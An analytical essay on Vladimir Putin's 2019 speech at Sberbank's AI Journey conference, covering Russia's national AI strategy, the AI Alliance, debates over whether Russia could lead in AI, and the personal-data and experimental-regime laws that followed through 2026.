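# Vladimir Putin's speech at Sberbank's AI Journey conference, Moscow, November 2019

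## The conference and the strategy Russia had just adopted

On Saturday 9 November 2019 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at AI Journey, a two-day conference in Moscow organised by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A month earlier Putin had approved the country's first national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, and in the speech he urged officials and companies to start turning it into products. TASS, Russia's state news agency, reported much of the speech in English for readers abroad.

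### Why a bank

The Russian state controls Sberbank. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, was Russia's economy minister until 2007 and has run the bank since then.

Before 2019 Russia had several AI plans but no common one. Samuel Bendett (2019), in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*, listed guiding principles from a conference at the Ministry of Defence in March 2018, a roadmap that private companies had promised for mid-2019, and the armed forces' separate work on aircraft, missiles and electronic warfare. After a meeting on 15 January 2019 with the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-backed development body, Putin told the government to submit proposals for a national strategy by 25 February. The government was to prepare them "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations", and Sberbank was the only company named.

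FORCE's *Russia to Open an International Institute on AI* carries a conference statement that Sberbank (called Sber since 2020) was directly involved in developing the strategy, though it is harder to establish how much of the final text came from the bank. In further orders, Putin also made other large companies responsible for the work, including the nuclear corporation Rosatom and Russian Railways, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The Ministry of Economic Development set up an AI subcommittee co-chaired by the minister and Gref. The ministry's notice is available in English as *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

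The reasons for choosing Sberbank over Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, can only be inferred. The bank had money, a very large amount of customer data and a state owner. It also had practical uses for the technology, such as the voice recognition and automated customer service mentioned in bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019).

### Two days at Expocentre

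AI Journey took place on 8 and 9 November at Moscow's Expocentre fairgrounds. ITMO's *Artificial Intelligence Journey Conference 2019* (2019), a notice from a St Petersburg university, lists science and applied research for the first day and business and national AI strategies for the second. One panel discussed world politics and quantum technology, according to Expocentre's *Vladimir Kononov invites IT specialists to Russian Week of High Technologies* (2019). More than 5,000 people from 20 countries attended, according to Invest in Regions, a Russian site for investors whose account of the event is promotional.

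Gref made the main business announcement on the Friday, saying that six organisations would form an AI Alliance: Sberbank, Yandex, the internet company Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state's sovereign fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund. He said that the Ministry of Economic Development would supervise the alliance, that Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov would be its partner in government, and that companies of any size could join (TASS, *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*). The members signed their agreement during the conference. Gazprom Neft was the only industrial company among them (TASS, *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*). The Moscow Times (2019) described Yandex and Mail.ru as putting aside their rivalry to take part.

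The agreement they signed was fairly loose. East-West Digital News, drawing on the business daily Vedomosti, reported that the AI Alliance would have no legal personality, although it could set up companies, funds or partnerships for particular projects. Members planned to develop and test AI components together, train staff, agree on principles for using data and help shape new regulation. They did not intend to ask for money from the state budget. MTS might contribute anonymised data from its 78 million customers, and the sovereign fund said it had already attracted $2 billion for Russian AI companies. The members had not yet produced a concrete plan dividing up projects and responsibilities.

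Sberbank also presented Christofari, a supercomputer named after the first holder of a Russian savings-bank book. Invest in Regions called it the most productive machine in Russia, and bne IntelliNews ranked it seventh in Europe. The bank planned to use it for its own AI services and, from December, to rent out capacity through its cloud business. Sberbank had developed the machine with Nvidia, the American chip designer. This fits poorly with the previous month's strategy, which called for data centres running on Russian processors.

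An international contest also ended at the conference. Entrants had to write a program that could pass a school examination using information from open sources. Some 350 people from 14 countries competed in 98 teams and submitted more than 2,300 solutions. The prize fund was 3 million roubles, including 1 million for the winner. Special prizes went to the best essay results and the best test results, so the programs evidently had to write as well as pick answers. According to Invest in Regions, the contest was meant to bring strong AI closer, meaning a system able to solve many different problems at a human level or above, which is far more than passing one examination requires.

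### Putin's session

Putin addressed the plenary session on the second day. The Kremlin's website lists the event as "Conference on artificial intelligence" and displays one line from it, about people's talent and energy being the key to success in AI and in technology generally (President of Russia, 2019).

TASS split its coverage of the speech by subject. In the longest report, Putin says that Russia should and could be among the world's leaders in AI, thanks those who worked on the strategy, calls on the state, business and the profession to act quickly together, and predicts that AI will rid the bureaucracy of its clumsiness. *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence* covers his proposal for a set of moral rules. In another report, he asks for many more programmers, mathematicians, computer linguists and data specialists, and for better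 training for them.

This outline relies on news reports that quote only Putin, so they do not establish who else spoke at the plenary or what Gref and Putin said to each other there. The reports also differ in their English wording. In TASS's version, Putin's test for state agencies and companies is their ability to strengthen the country's "technological solvency". Invest in Regions has "technological viability", which is a rather different idea in English.

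A separate discussion, "Social AI: Technologies to Benefit Society", opened the same day and is easy to confuse with the president's session. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy at Sberbank, moderated it. The speakers included Maxim Oreshkin, the economy minister; Dmitry Peskov, the president's special representative for digital development; and Olga Uskova, the founder of Cognitive Technologies. They discussed job losses and the risk of critical errors. They did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment in Russia in the coming years, but thought people in every profession would have to keep teaching themselves to stay competitive.

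### In what sense it was the first

Russian sources disagree about when AI Journey began. RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал бизнес объединиться для развития ИИ-решений* (2026) dates the event from 2019, and Invest in Regions called it "a new platform" in 2019. TASS's *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow* (2025) counted the 2025 conference as the tenth, and Vedomosti's *Путин принимает участие в конференции AI Journey* (2026) counted the next one as the eleventh. If the conference was held once a year, the first was in 2016 and the 2019 conference was the fourth.

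The higher count was in use by 2021, when Vedyakhin spoke of the sixth year and said, in Financial IT's *Artificial Intelligence Journey, Sber's International AI/DS Conference, Opens* (2021), that the bank laid the foundations of AI Journey in 2016. Business Report's *Moscow* (2022), a sponsored article, describes the 2022 conference as the seventh.

In 2016 Sberbank ran a series called Sberbank Data Science Journey. It opened with an online contest in which participants used old bank transactions, anonymised and deliberately distorted, to work out customers' demographic profile or predict their future spending (Moscow State University, 2016). The prize fund was 900,000 roubles. The series ended on 12 November with a Data Science Day of talks by Russian and foreign specialists. The bank held another Data Science Day in November 2017, which several hundred machine-learning specialists attended,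 according to HSE University's *Second Summer School on Bayesian Methods in Deep Learning announced* (2017). These are very probably the first two conferences in the count, given the organiser, the month, the word "Journey" and the pairing of a contest with a day of talks. However, Vedyakhin did not name them in his remark, and the count is right only if there was also an event in 2018.

The 2019 conference was most likely the first under the AI Journey name, and certainly the first with Putin. Oreshkin, by then a presidential aide, said in 2021 that Putin was taking part for the third year (World Trade Center Moscow, 2021). A gathering of several hundred data analysts had become an occasion for the head of state after AI gained the backing of a presidential decree.

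### Decree No. 490

The strategy took longer than the January order allowed. On 30 May, at a meeting in Moscow on AI development, Putin was still describing what the strategy would need, including special regimes for private investment, as Interfax's *Russia should set up special regimes for AI investment* reported. In June, he said at the St Petersburg economic forum that a decree might follow. Decree No. 490 came on 10 October, and the government published it the next day.

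TASS's *Putin approves National Strategy for AI until 2030* (2019) repeats a forecast from the St Petersburg speech that the world market for AI products would grow almost 17-fold by 2024, to about $500 billion. The strategy itself gives a much lower forecast, with the market growing from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion in 2024 (CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, 2019). Both forecasts are attributed to unnamed experts.

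The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and can achieve results on specific tasks "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual work. The set includes infrastructure, software and data-handling procedures. Read literally, the definition excludes any system that does a task worse than a person. The machine learning of 2019 falls under weak AI, which solves only specialised problems. Basic research must aim at strong AI, although the strategy warns that success there could also have harmful social effects.

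The strategy's overall goals are a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide. One of its binding principles is technological sovereignty, meaning a necessary level of self-sufficiency, achieved mainly by using Russian technology. Another is transparency, which requires that people be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results. Earlier in the document, the strategy describes neural networks as extremely difficult to interpret, but it offers no method for making them easier to interpret.

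The strategy generally favours light regulation, warning that excessive rules could slow development. It proposes temporary exemptions from ordinary rules, called experimental legal regimes, to widen access to data, especially anonymised data. Public authorities would get priority access to the public data platforms. Information systems could make some decisions on the state's behalf, except where these might infringe people's rights or where public safety is at stake. The strategy also calls for ethical rules for dealing with AI.

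The targets have two dates, 2024 and 2030:

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Significantly more articles and citations, registered inventions and applications in use | No separate target |
| Software | Russian open-source AI libraries in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms, open to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks, including medical, speech and video-surveillance data |
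| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Those processors in wide use in Russia and abroad; data centres running on them |
| People | Significantly more specialists, with high salaries | No shortage of specialists; Russian universities in leading positions worldwide |
| Law | The legal conditions that the strategy requires | A flexible system of regulation that guarantees public safety |

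None of these targets contains a figure. Almost any growth could count as "significantly more", but the microprocessor target is specific and easy to fail.

The decree gave the government until 15 December 2019 to amend the national programme "Digital Economy" and approve a federal project, "Artificial Intelligence", within it. The government must also report to the president on progress every year and set aside money for the strategy when it drafts the federal budgets for 2020 to 2030. The decree names no sum, and under the strategy state companies and private investors are also expected to pay.

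The government also had to supply the missing figures. It had to work with a new association of companies and scientific organisations working on AI to write an action plan with indicators, a method for calculating them and target values for 2024 and 2030. The association would also help prepare amendments to the strategy every three years. The AI Alliance that Gref announced four weeks later closely matches the business half of that description. If the alliance was the intended association, the companies with the most to gain from the plan would also help decide how to measure its success.

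## What Putin claimed about leadership in AI

The strategy committed Russia to seeking a leading position in AI, and Putin gave the reasons in his speech a month later. According to TASS, he said that safe and comfortable cities, health care, education, transport, space and ocean exploration, and national defence all depend largely on success in AI, "both now and in the near future". He argued that a country that rejects change may find that its strength, however great today, quickly becomes outdated and "could even equal zero". He also said that Russia has an advantage in its teaching of mathematics, physics and other sciences, and of the humanities. He concluded that Russia should and can become "one of the global leaders in the artificial intelligence field".

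Putin's remarks about public services, defence and decline are relevant to whether Russia should lead in AI. He gives less support for the harder claim, that Russia can lead, because only his remark about teaching is relevant to it.

### Whether Russia needed to lead

"Success in AI" can mean using the technology well or developing it. A hospital can improve its diagnoses with foreign software, and Sberbank had just built its supercomputer with Nvidia. Better health care and transport are reasons to adopt AI, but they are reasons to lead in it only if foreign suppliers might refuse to sell it.

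In May 2019, six months before the speech, the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei, which lost access to various American components. Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), partly attributes Putin's sense of urgency to this affair. Putin's case for Russian-made AI is strongest in defence, although he listed it last, because few states would sell their best military systems to a rival. Nocetti also found that the armed forces and the arms industry dominated Russian AI, although the national strategy does not mention military uses. The Ministry of Defence had been working since 2015 on a plan to automate 30% of its military platforms by 2025.

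The warning about strength falling to zero is harder to test, because it concerns only what could happen. The decline of Russian electronics gives it some support. Production collapsed after the breakup of the Soviet Union, and by 2009 Russia made 0.44% of the world's chips, according to a figure Nocetti cites. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons and energy exports, and Nocetti describes its political and diplomatic power in 2020 as growing while its economic power declined, which would be surprising if a country's strength closely followed its technology.

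Putin has used the same idea on other occasions. In December 2020 he told the AI Journey conference about corporations and countries that "slept through" a technological breakthrough and disappeared from the historical stage overnight, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype*. Even if he is right about them, their example is a warning against refusing change, which a country in tenth place has not done.

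### Whether Russia could lead

Nocetti's study contains the fullest set of objections from the time, starting with Russia's spending. He puts Russia's budget for AI at $6.1 billion, up from $1.3 billion, compared with a Chinese plan worth $148 billion. The comparison is rough, because he gives no period for the Russian sum and does not separate civilian from military spending. He also attributes the increase to the presidential decree, which names no sum, so the figure probably comes from another document. According to his figures, Russia's spending on research of all kinds, as a share of its economy, was about half that of France and a quarter that of Israel or South Korea.

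On talent, Nocetti largely accepts Putin's premise about teaching but denies that his conclusion follows from it. Russia trains good mathematicians and programmers but loses many of them to Silicon Valley, Israel and Britain. Russian developers earned on average about a quarter of an American salary. In a 2018 survey, 57% of Russians under 30 said they would like to work abroad. Between 2005 and 2016, the country lost more than 140,000 researchers across all fields, not just AI, according to the OECD. Nocetti also describes an "internal brain drain", in which scientists stay in Russia but work for foreign companies. Samsung opened an AI centre in Moscow in 2018, and Huawei planned to hire more than 1,000 specialists in AI and telecommunications for its two Russian research centres.

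Russia's private industry was weak compared with that of the leading countries. The federal budget paid for 67% of Russian research and development in 2018, whereas private sources paid for 77% in the United States and 79% in China. Nocetti also describes a "taming" of Russia's internet companies, in which the state forced them to cooperate with the government. This could help the government in the short run but discourage the founders and investors a leading industry needs.

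The hardware figures are the most damaging to Putin's claims about leadership in AI. Russia reportedly imported 80% of its information technology in 2016. In 2017, its 50 best supercomputers together had less computing power than any one of the world's top nine. Sberbank's new supercomputer ranked 29th in the world in November 2019, an improvement, but Russia could not have built another like it without American chips.

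There was also a reasonable case that Russia was strong in AI. It is one of the few countries with large internet platforms of its own, including Yandex and VK, and Nocetti points out that this limits how much data American and Chinese companies can collect there. Teams from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology had won prizes financed by Google and Amazon. The country also had a long tradition in the field. In the 1980s, the work of the Soviet mathematician Dmitry Pospelov led to more than 300 specialised systems for tasks such as maintenance, diagnostics and decision support, although this work lapsed in the 1990s.

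Eurasia Daily Monitor was more hopeful than Nocetti. It cited Russia's training in mathematics and physics, wide access to mobile networks and the internet, and the popularity of computing and AI as careers among young Russians. It also suggested that strong government control might become a competitive advantage in the short to medium term. That was plausible for facial recognition, where the state is a large customer and can supply the cameras. According to Nocetti, by January 2020 Moscow had a network of 175,000 cameras using software from the Russian company NtechLab.

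These strengths fit a country that does well in a few areas, and Nocetti expected Moscow to protect such "niches of expertise". Whether that makes Russia "one of the global leaders" depends on how many countries count as leaders, and Putin named no rank. Nocetti thought the real goal might be a place among the top five AI powers, but Russia was still far from that on the measures he collected. It ranked 14th for AI patents and 29th of 194 countries in an index of AI readiness, between Iceland and Portugal.

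### Strong AI as a step into the unknown

Putin also spoke about a more distant prospect, strong AI. Sputnik's *Putin Explains How AI Research Can Help Bring About New Civilisational Breakthroughs* quotes him comparing AI research with the Age of Discovery and with spaceflight. He called each "a step into the unknown" and said AI brought together so many branches of knowledge that it had almost no historical parallel. He said this applied above all to strong AI, which might become "a foundation and a breakthrough for the entire civilisation". He called this an "attractive challenge" for young people who were not afraid to dream and work hard.

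Sputnik's report contains no date for strong AI and no claim that Russia was close to it. The passage seems meant to recruit young people, and the comparison with space would have appealed to a Russian audience, since the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. But American astronauts landed on the Moon eight years after Yuri Gagarin's flight, and neither country gained a monopoly on space. If strong AI followed the same pattern, several countries would share the benefits and the risks.

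Six months earlier, according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, Putin had wanted "universal solutions" that would work in any industry, as well as algorithms for highly specialised tasks. This was not yet a call for strong AI, since software can work in many industries without matching the full range of human abilities.

### "Ruler of the world", monopoly and sovereignty

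Putin's best-known remark on AI comes from 2017, and writers still use it to sum up his views. *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents it as an "outlook on geopolitical dominance". Putin made a weaker claim in the 2019 speech, and between the remark and the speech he had changed what he said it would take to rule the world.

He made the original remark on 1 September 2017, in a "science lesson" for students in Yaroslavl at the start of the school year. AP's *Putin* (2017) reports that he spoke of "colossal opportunities and threats" and then said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) noted that some outlets had recast this as a plan for Russia to take over the world. In the same talk, Putin warned against a monopoly and said that if Russia became the leader,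 it would share its know-how with the world, as it shared its nuclear technology.

Sharing AI the way Russia shares nuclear technology, as the offer proposes, would mean selling access on Russian terms. Russia exports power stations and fuel under contracts that tie the buyer to it for decades, and it does not export weapon designs.

| Idea | Date and occasion | Wording in English |
|---|---|---|
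| The leader rules | 1 September 2017, talk to students in Yaroslavl | The leader "will be the ruler of the world" (AP) |
| A monopoly is dangerous | The same talk | "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" (AP) |
| A monopolist rules | 30 May 2019, meeting on AI in Moscow | Those with a monopoly "will rule the world" (TASS) |
| Technological sovereignty | The same meeting | "we, of course, must ensure technological sovereignty" (TASS) |
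| One of several leaders | 9 November 2019, AI Journey | "one of the global leaders" (TASS) |

Taken literally, the first and last of these remarks conflict, because a single ruler of the world leaves no room for several leaders. The May 2019 version mostly resolves this. If only a monopolist can rule, a group of strong competitors prevents anyone from ruling, and joining that group is a sensible aim for Russia.

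Which version is closer to the truth depends on how fast a lead grows. Meyer connected Putin's warning with a fear held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk that AI might go from its present state to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, so quickly that every competing project would be left behind. Second place would then be worth very little. If competitors can instead copy each advance within months or a few years, several countries can stay near the front and a temporary lead gives nobody control.

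Technological sovereignty is a separate goal from leadership. A country can build adequate systems of its own but remain well behind the leaders, or it can do excellent work on imported chips and lose it all when the supplier withdraws. In May 2019 Putin called sovereignty in AI the most important condition for the viability of Russian business, the quality of life and the country's security. Nocetti saw a tension between this aim and Russia's growing reliance on China. Huawei, for example, announced at AI Journey that it wanted to build an "AI ecosystem" in Russia by 2025. A Chinese supplier that replaced American ones could also cut Russia off.

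### What became of the claim after 2019

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that danger real, which gave Putin more reason to want Russian AI but also made it harder to build. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia stopped its sales there and later closed its Russian office. Many specialists also left. In December 2022 Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the staff of IT companies. His figure covers one year and all of IT, and some of those people kept working for Russian employers.

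At AI Journey on 24 November 2023, Putin said that Russia was a step ahead of certain countries in some areas but still had to catch up, TASS reported. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) named the United States and China as the countries leading the field. GZERO Media also described Russia as lagging, and said American firms such as Google and OpenAI dominated large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

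Putin's warning about monopoly had also changed. In May 2019 the monopolist could have been anyone, but in 2023 he meant the West. His concern was partly about the Russian market more than world power. He called the "monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia" unacceptable and dangerous, in GZERO Media's translation. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he also accused Western models of xenophobia and of "cancelling" Russian culture, and called for models rooted in Russia's own traditions. A decent model trained on plenty of Russian text can meet that demand without being among the best in the world.

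Before his speech in December 2024, Putin toured an exhibition on generative AI with Gref and saw GigaChat, Sber's answer to ChatGPT (President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). The following year he said that even leading countries were competing to have their own basic language models (TASS, *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*). He also ruled out "a critical dependence on systems controlled by others", calling this a matter of state, technological and even "value-based" sovereignty (Sputnik, 2025). This applied the May 2019 argument to language models. A national model is evidence of some independence, but it may not be competitive or run on Russian chips.

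Putin made a much bolder claim on 19 November 2026. After meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told a press conference that Russia had a global advantage in AI. RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports this in a single sentence, without reasons or figures. The remark is therefore weak evidence of such an advantage, particularly since Putin had spoken three years earlier of catching up.

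A week later, at AI Journey on 26 November, he returned to his 2017 remark. Russian outlets ran opposite headlines. Infox's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported a renewed warning that the countries leading in AI would become rulers of the world, and quoted him as saying he had said so "10 years ago", though it was nine. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that he had revised the idea, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, which now requires people and autonomous systems to work together. RT's *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) supports RBC's reading, reporting him as saying that just having the most advanced tools is no longer enough. He probably recalled the old line and then qualified it, which would explain both headlines.

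Putin still feared dependence. He said that Russia must not end up cut off from AI technology by others, and proposed a system of public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly, according to Vedomosti. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported that he also wanted AI to spread to all areas of the economy and people's lives. If superiority comes from how well people use AI, a country can trail in building models and still hope to do well. That doctrine is more convenient for Russia than the one of 2017, and it brings Putin closer to the easiest part of his 2019 argument to defend, the case for adopting AI.

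## What he asked of the state, and what he said about data

Putin said that government agencies, state corporations and companies partly owned by the state "bear the greatest responsibility" for adopting AI, in Invest in Regions' translation. He intended to judge them mainly by what they did for the country's technological strength.

This is an odd test for a bank like Sberbank, which normally answers to its owners for profit and to its depositors for safety. Putin did not explain how to measure technological strength or how to weigh it against profit and safety. Sberbank's supercomputer, for example, could have counted for or against its managers, because it added to Russia's computing power but ran on American chips.

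Putin wanted universities and colleges to become leaders in AI, TASS reported, but he did not say how many more specialists they should train. *Putin Seeks to Plug Gaps in Russia's State-Driven Tech Efforts* (Bendett, 2020) quotes Konstantin Vorontsov, head of the machine intelligence laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who said in January 2020 that Russia had thousands of good engineers and needed hundreds of thousands. Vorontsov thought there were only a few years to organise the training, including retraining for people who already had jobs.

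Putin also wanted AI to change how the government works. He expected it to make administration faster and far more transparent, and he linked this to social stability. According to TASS, he said people would only then see "what and how the authorities do" and what guides their decisions.

However, a system can be fast without being open. An online system that applies published rules can show an applicant which rule decided the case. A neural network trained on past decisions may be just as fast, but even its developers may be unable to say why it refused someone. AI makes officials' decisions easier to see only if the government chooses systems whose decisions can be explained and publishes the explanations. In the reported parts of the speech, Putin did not ask for either.

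### Aims and deadlines

The requests in the speech had no budget and no dates. Deadlines came in the president's written orders, both before the speech and long after it:

| Date and form | Task | Deadline or money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019, decree | Approve a federal AI project and set aside budget money for the strategy | 15 December 2019 for the project; no sum |
| November 2019, speech | Turn the strategy into products that people want | "as quickly as possible" |
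| November 2019, speech | Train many more AI specialists | None |
| November 2019, speech | Make administration faster and more open | None |
| September 2026, order | Give scientists access to Russian AI models for research | 1 March 2027 |
| November 2026, order | Approve a programme of data centres in coal-mining regions | End of 2026; first report by 15 January 2027 |

The speech was still important without dates, because Russian officials have good reason to act when the president names a priority. But without deadlines, nobody could later show that a ministry or university had missed a target set in the speech.

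### Why companies wanted data

The English reports of the speech hardly mention data. TASS's main report and Invest in Regions' account contain no proposal about whose data developers should be allowed to use or how it should be protected, and TASS's report on training mentions only "data processing specialists". Putin's policy on data is clearer from the strategy he had just signed, which favoured wider access to anonymised data, and from what he said the following year.

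A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, so a company with few of them has to collect or buy more. Sberbank had the payment records of tens of millions of customers, but a bank deciding whether to lend would also like to know about the applicant's job, property, taxes and other debts. Government agencies hold much of that information. A company developing medical software needs scans and diagnoses, most of which are in public clinics.

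Russia's 2006 law on personal data limited the data that AI developers could use. Under the law, a company needs a legal ground for using someone's data, most often consent, and can use the data only for the purpose for which it collected it. Bendett reports that Sergey Garbuk, who chaired an AI group at the state-owned Russian Venture Company, complained that developers of medical AI had to get written consent from every person whose data they wanted to use. That requirement makes it almost impossible to use a hospital archive with a million old scans.

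Anonymising data by removing names often protects people less than it seems to. The movements of an unnamed phone usually show where it is kept overnight, which makes its owner easy to identify. The risk grows when companies combine their records. Bank payments joined to phone locations would be far better for predicting what people will do than either set alone, but also far easier to trace back to individuals. This is a serious problem for the AI Alliance, whose members include both a bank and a mobile operator.

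Russian lawyers were still discussing the conflict years later. In the law journal *Zakon*, Shchennikova (2025) calls personal data the main resource for developing AI that serves public interests, but also points to the risks of building large databases.

### The January 2020 request and the Moscow law

In his annual address to parliament in January 2020, Putin asked for a package of laws that would create "a flexible mechanism of experimental legal regimes" for technologies such as AI, along with modern rules for the trade in big data, Bendett reports. He had already asked for a flexible legal base in May 2019, according to Interfax. He gave no details in January, but this time parliament acted within months.

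On 24 April 2020 Putin signed Federal Law No. 123-FZ, which set up a five-year AI experiment in Moscow starting on 1 July. Although the experiment covered only one city, it needed a federal law because it made an exception to the national rules on personal data.

To take part, a company or sole trader registered in Moscow had to join a register kept by the city. It could then sign an agreement with the city authorities and process anonymised personal data, including health data, without the consent of the people it came from. It had to keep the data in Moscow and could not pass it to anyone outside the register. A company that lost its place on the register had to destroy the data.

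Under the old rules, a Moscow company that wanted to train a program to find tumours on lung scans would have to trace each patient and ask for a signature. Under the experiment, someone removes the patients' names and other identifying details, then the company signs its agreement and starts training. This solves Garbuk's problem, but patients can no longer refuse.

The duty to destroy data also protects patients less than it appears to. The company can delete every scan and still have a program trained on them, and some AI models can reproduce parts of their training data. Patients' protection depends mostly on how well the data is anonymised, which they cannot check.

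The city government wrote the experiment's detailed rules, ran many of the clinics and cameras that produced the data, and was a likely customer for the finished products. These roles probably made the experiment easier to start, but they also meant that the authority responsible for protecting residents' data had much to gain from its use.

### From Moscow to the whole country

A second law, No. 258-FZ of 31 July 2020, allowed experimental legal regimes across Russia in fields such as medicine, transport, farming and finance. A company or public body proposes a regime and names the rules it wants lifted, and the government decides whether to approve it for a limited period. The best-known result is in transport, where driverless lorries began carrying goods on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg in 2023. In 2024 parliament added rules on harm caused by AI during such trials, including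 compulsory insurance. Experiments with personal data are harder to defend than lorry trials, because stopping the experiment does not undo a leak of medical records.

Russia still uses experimental regimes. In September 2026 Putin ordered officials to consider one for AI in Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea coast, according to Profil's *Путин поручил обеспечить сбор данных для обучения российских ИИ-моделей* (2026).

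Access to the state's own data took longer. At the next AI Journey, on 4 December 2020, Putin said he wanted developers to be able to use it. CNA (2020), an American research organisation, reprinted the speech in its newsletter on Russian AI. The main law on the subject, No. 233-FZ, did not come until August 2024.

Since 1 September 2025, this 2024 law has also allowed the Ministry of Digital Development to require organisations that hold personal data to anonymise it and send it to a state system. Large companies that had hoped in 2019 to get more data from the state may therefore have to hand over some of their own. Approved Russian users can analyse the data inside the system but cannot take it out.

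Keeping the data inside one system has an advantage over the Moscow arrangement, because companies hold no copies that they might fail to destroy. But a single store of data about most of the population is a far more valuable target for thieves, and anyone who got into it could combine records that used to be in separate places. The state also becomes both the largest user of the data and the judge of whether the anonymisation is good enough.

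### The case for and against leaving it to the state

In January 2020, Bendett's main criticism of the Russian approach was that Russia was only beginning to get private venture funds that let entrepreneurs fail and move on to another project, as they can in the West. Failure could also be legally dangerous. Putin himself said that technology entrepreneurs should have the right to take risks without an unsuccessful project automatically counting as misuse of funds and possibly leading to criminal prosecution.

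That remark points to a difficulty with making state companies responsible for AI. Research often fails, and investors may expect to lose money on most of the projects they back. An official who spends public money on twenty projects and gets one success must explain the other nineteen to auditors, perhaps to prosecutors. The safest choice is to buy something that already works, which does little for technological strength. Bendett saw one hopeful sign in the new prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, who had a degree in information technology and had modernised the tax service's online systems.

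Security is one reason for the government's approach. In November 2025 Putin said that Russia should rely solely on its own technology in state administration, security and law enforcement, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025). In the same speech, he argued that generative models can influence how people see the world and so shape the thinking of entire countries, as TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* reports. If that is right, a purely commercial market could create a political problem for Russia by leaving it reliant on foreign chatbots, even excellent ones.

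With few private investors in 2019, and fewer foreign ones after 2022, only the state and the companies close to it could pay for large models. According to CSET's summary, the economy ministry's December 2019 plan had counted on foreign capital and knowledge, but sanctions later removed much of that support. Sber could go on developing GigaChat largely because it was a rich, state-owned bank. The approach has produced national models, as Putin wanted, but it has done much less for the small companies Bendett was worried about.

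### Money and the revised strategy

The sums were smaller than Putin's language suggested. In December 2020 he said that Russia was putting "serious resources, both financial and administrative" into AI, and that the aim was not to buy high-status gadgets, TASS reported. The federal AI project, approved that year, planned to spend about 30 billion roubles (roughly $400 million at the time) from 2021 to 2024, with part of the money coming from companies. Nocetti's figure for Russia's AI budget is about fifteen times as large, which is a reason to doubt that the civilian strategy could rely on all of that money.

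The government's actual spending is harder to establish because the yearly progress reports under Decree No. 490 go to the president, and the decree does not require the government to publish them. Sber and Yandex also did some of the most important spending, outside the federal project. A plan of 30 billion roubles might therefore understate Russia's effort even if ministries spent less than they had promised.

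In November 2023 Putin promised a much more ambitious strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*. The revision he approved in February 2024 contains figures, unlike the first version. By 2030 Russia is to have one exaflop of computing power for AI (a billion billion calculations a second), up from 0.073 in 2022, and universities are to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000. At 15,500 a year, universities would need more than six years to train 100,000 people, the minimum implied by Vorontsov's "hundreds of thousands". Most of the rest would have to come from retraining.

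### The headquarters and the plans of 2026

At AI Journey in November 2025, Putin ordered the creation of a headquarters to direct AI development across the country. Ministries, regions and large companies had each been running their own AI projects, and the economy ministry had had an AI subcommittee since 2019. Creating a more powerful body suggests that Putin did not think the existing arrangements had coordinated this work. The headquarters could settle disputes between ministries, but Russia would still lack private investors and engineers.

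A year later, on 26 November 2026, he called for another revision of the strategy, looking ahead to 2036, and for a national action plan. Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia must rebuild its management, production, economy and social services so that people and autonomous systems can work together. In 2019 he had argued more narrowly that AI should change how the government works.

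Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, sets out four requests that Putin made in support of Russian models:

- digitise large amounts of reliable data and use it to train them;
- give users of every mobile operating system in Russia a page where they can choose an AI model or agent, including Russian ones;
- create conditions for the faster spread of Russian models, so that investing in them pays;
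- use AI more widely in research and in national technology projects.

The request about phones might help competition the most, because a developer with a good model still needs a way to reach people whose phones come with another developer's. But it may mainly help Sber and Yandex, which already have the best-known Russian products.

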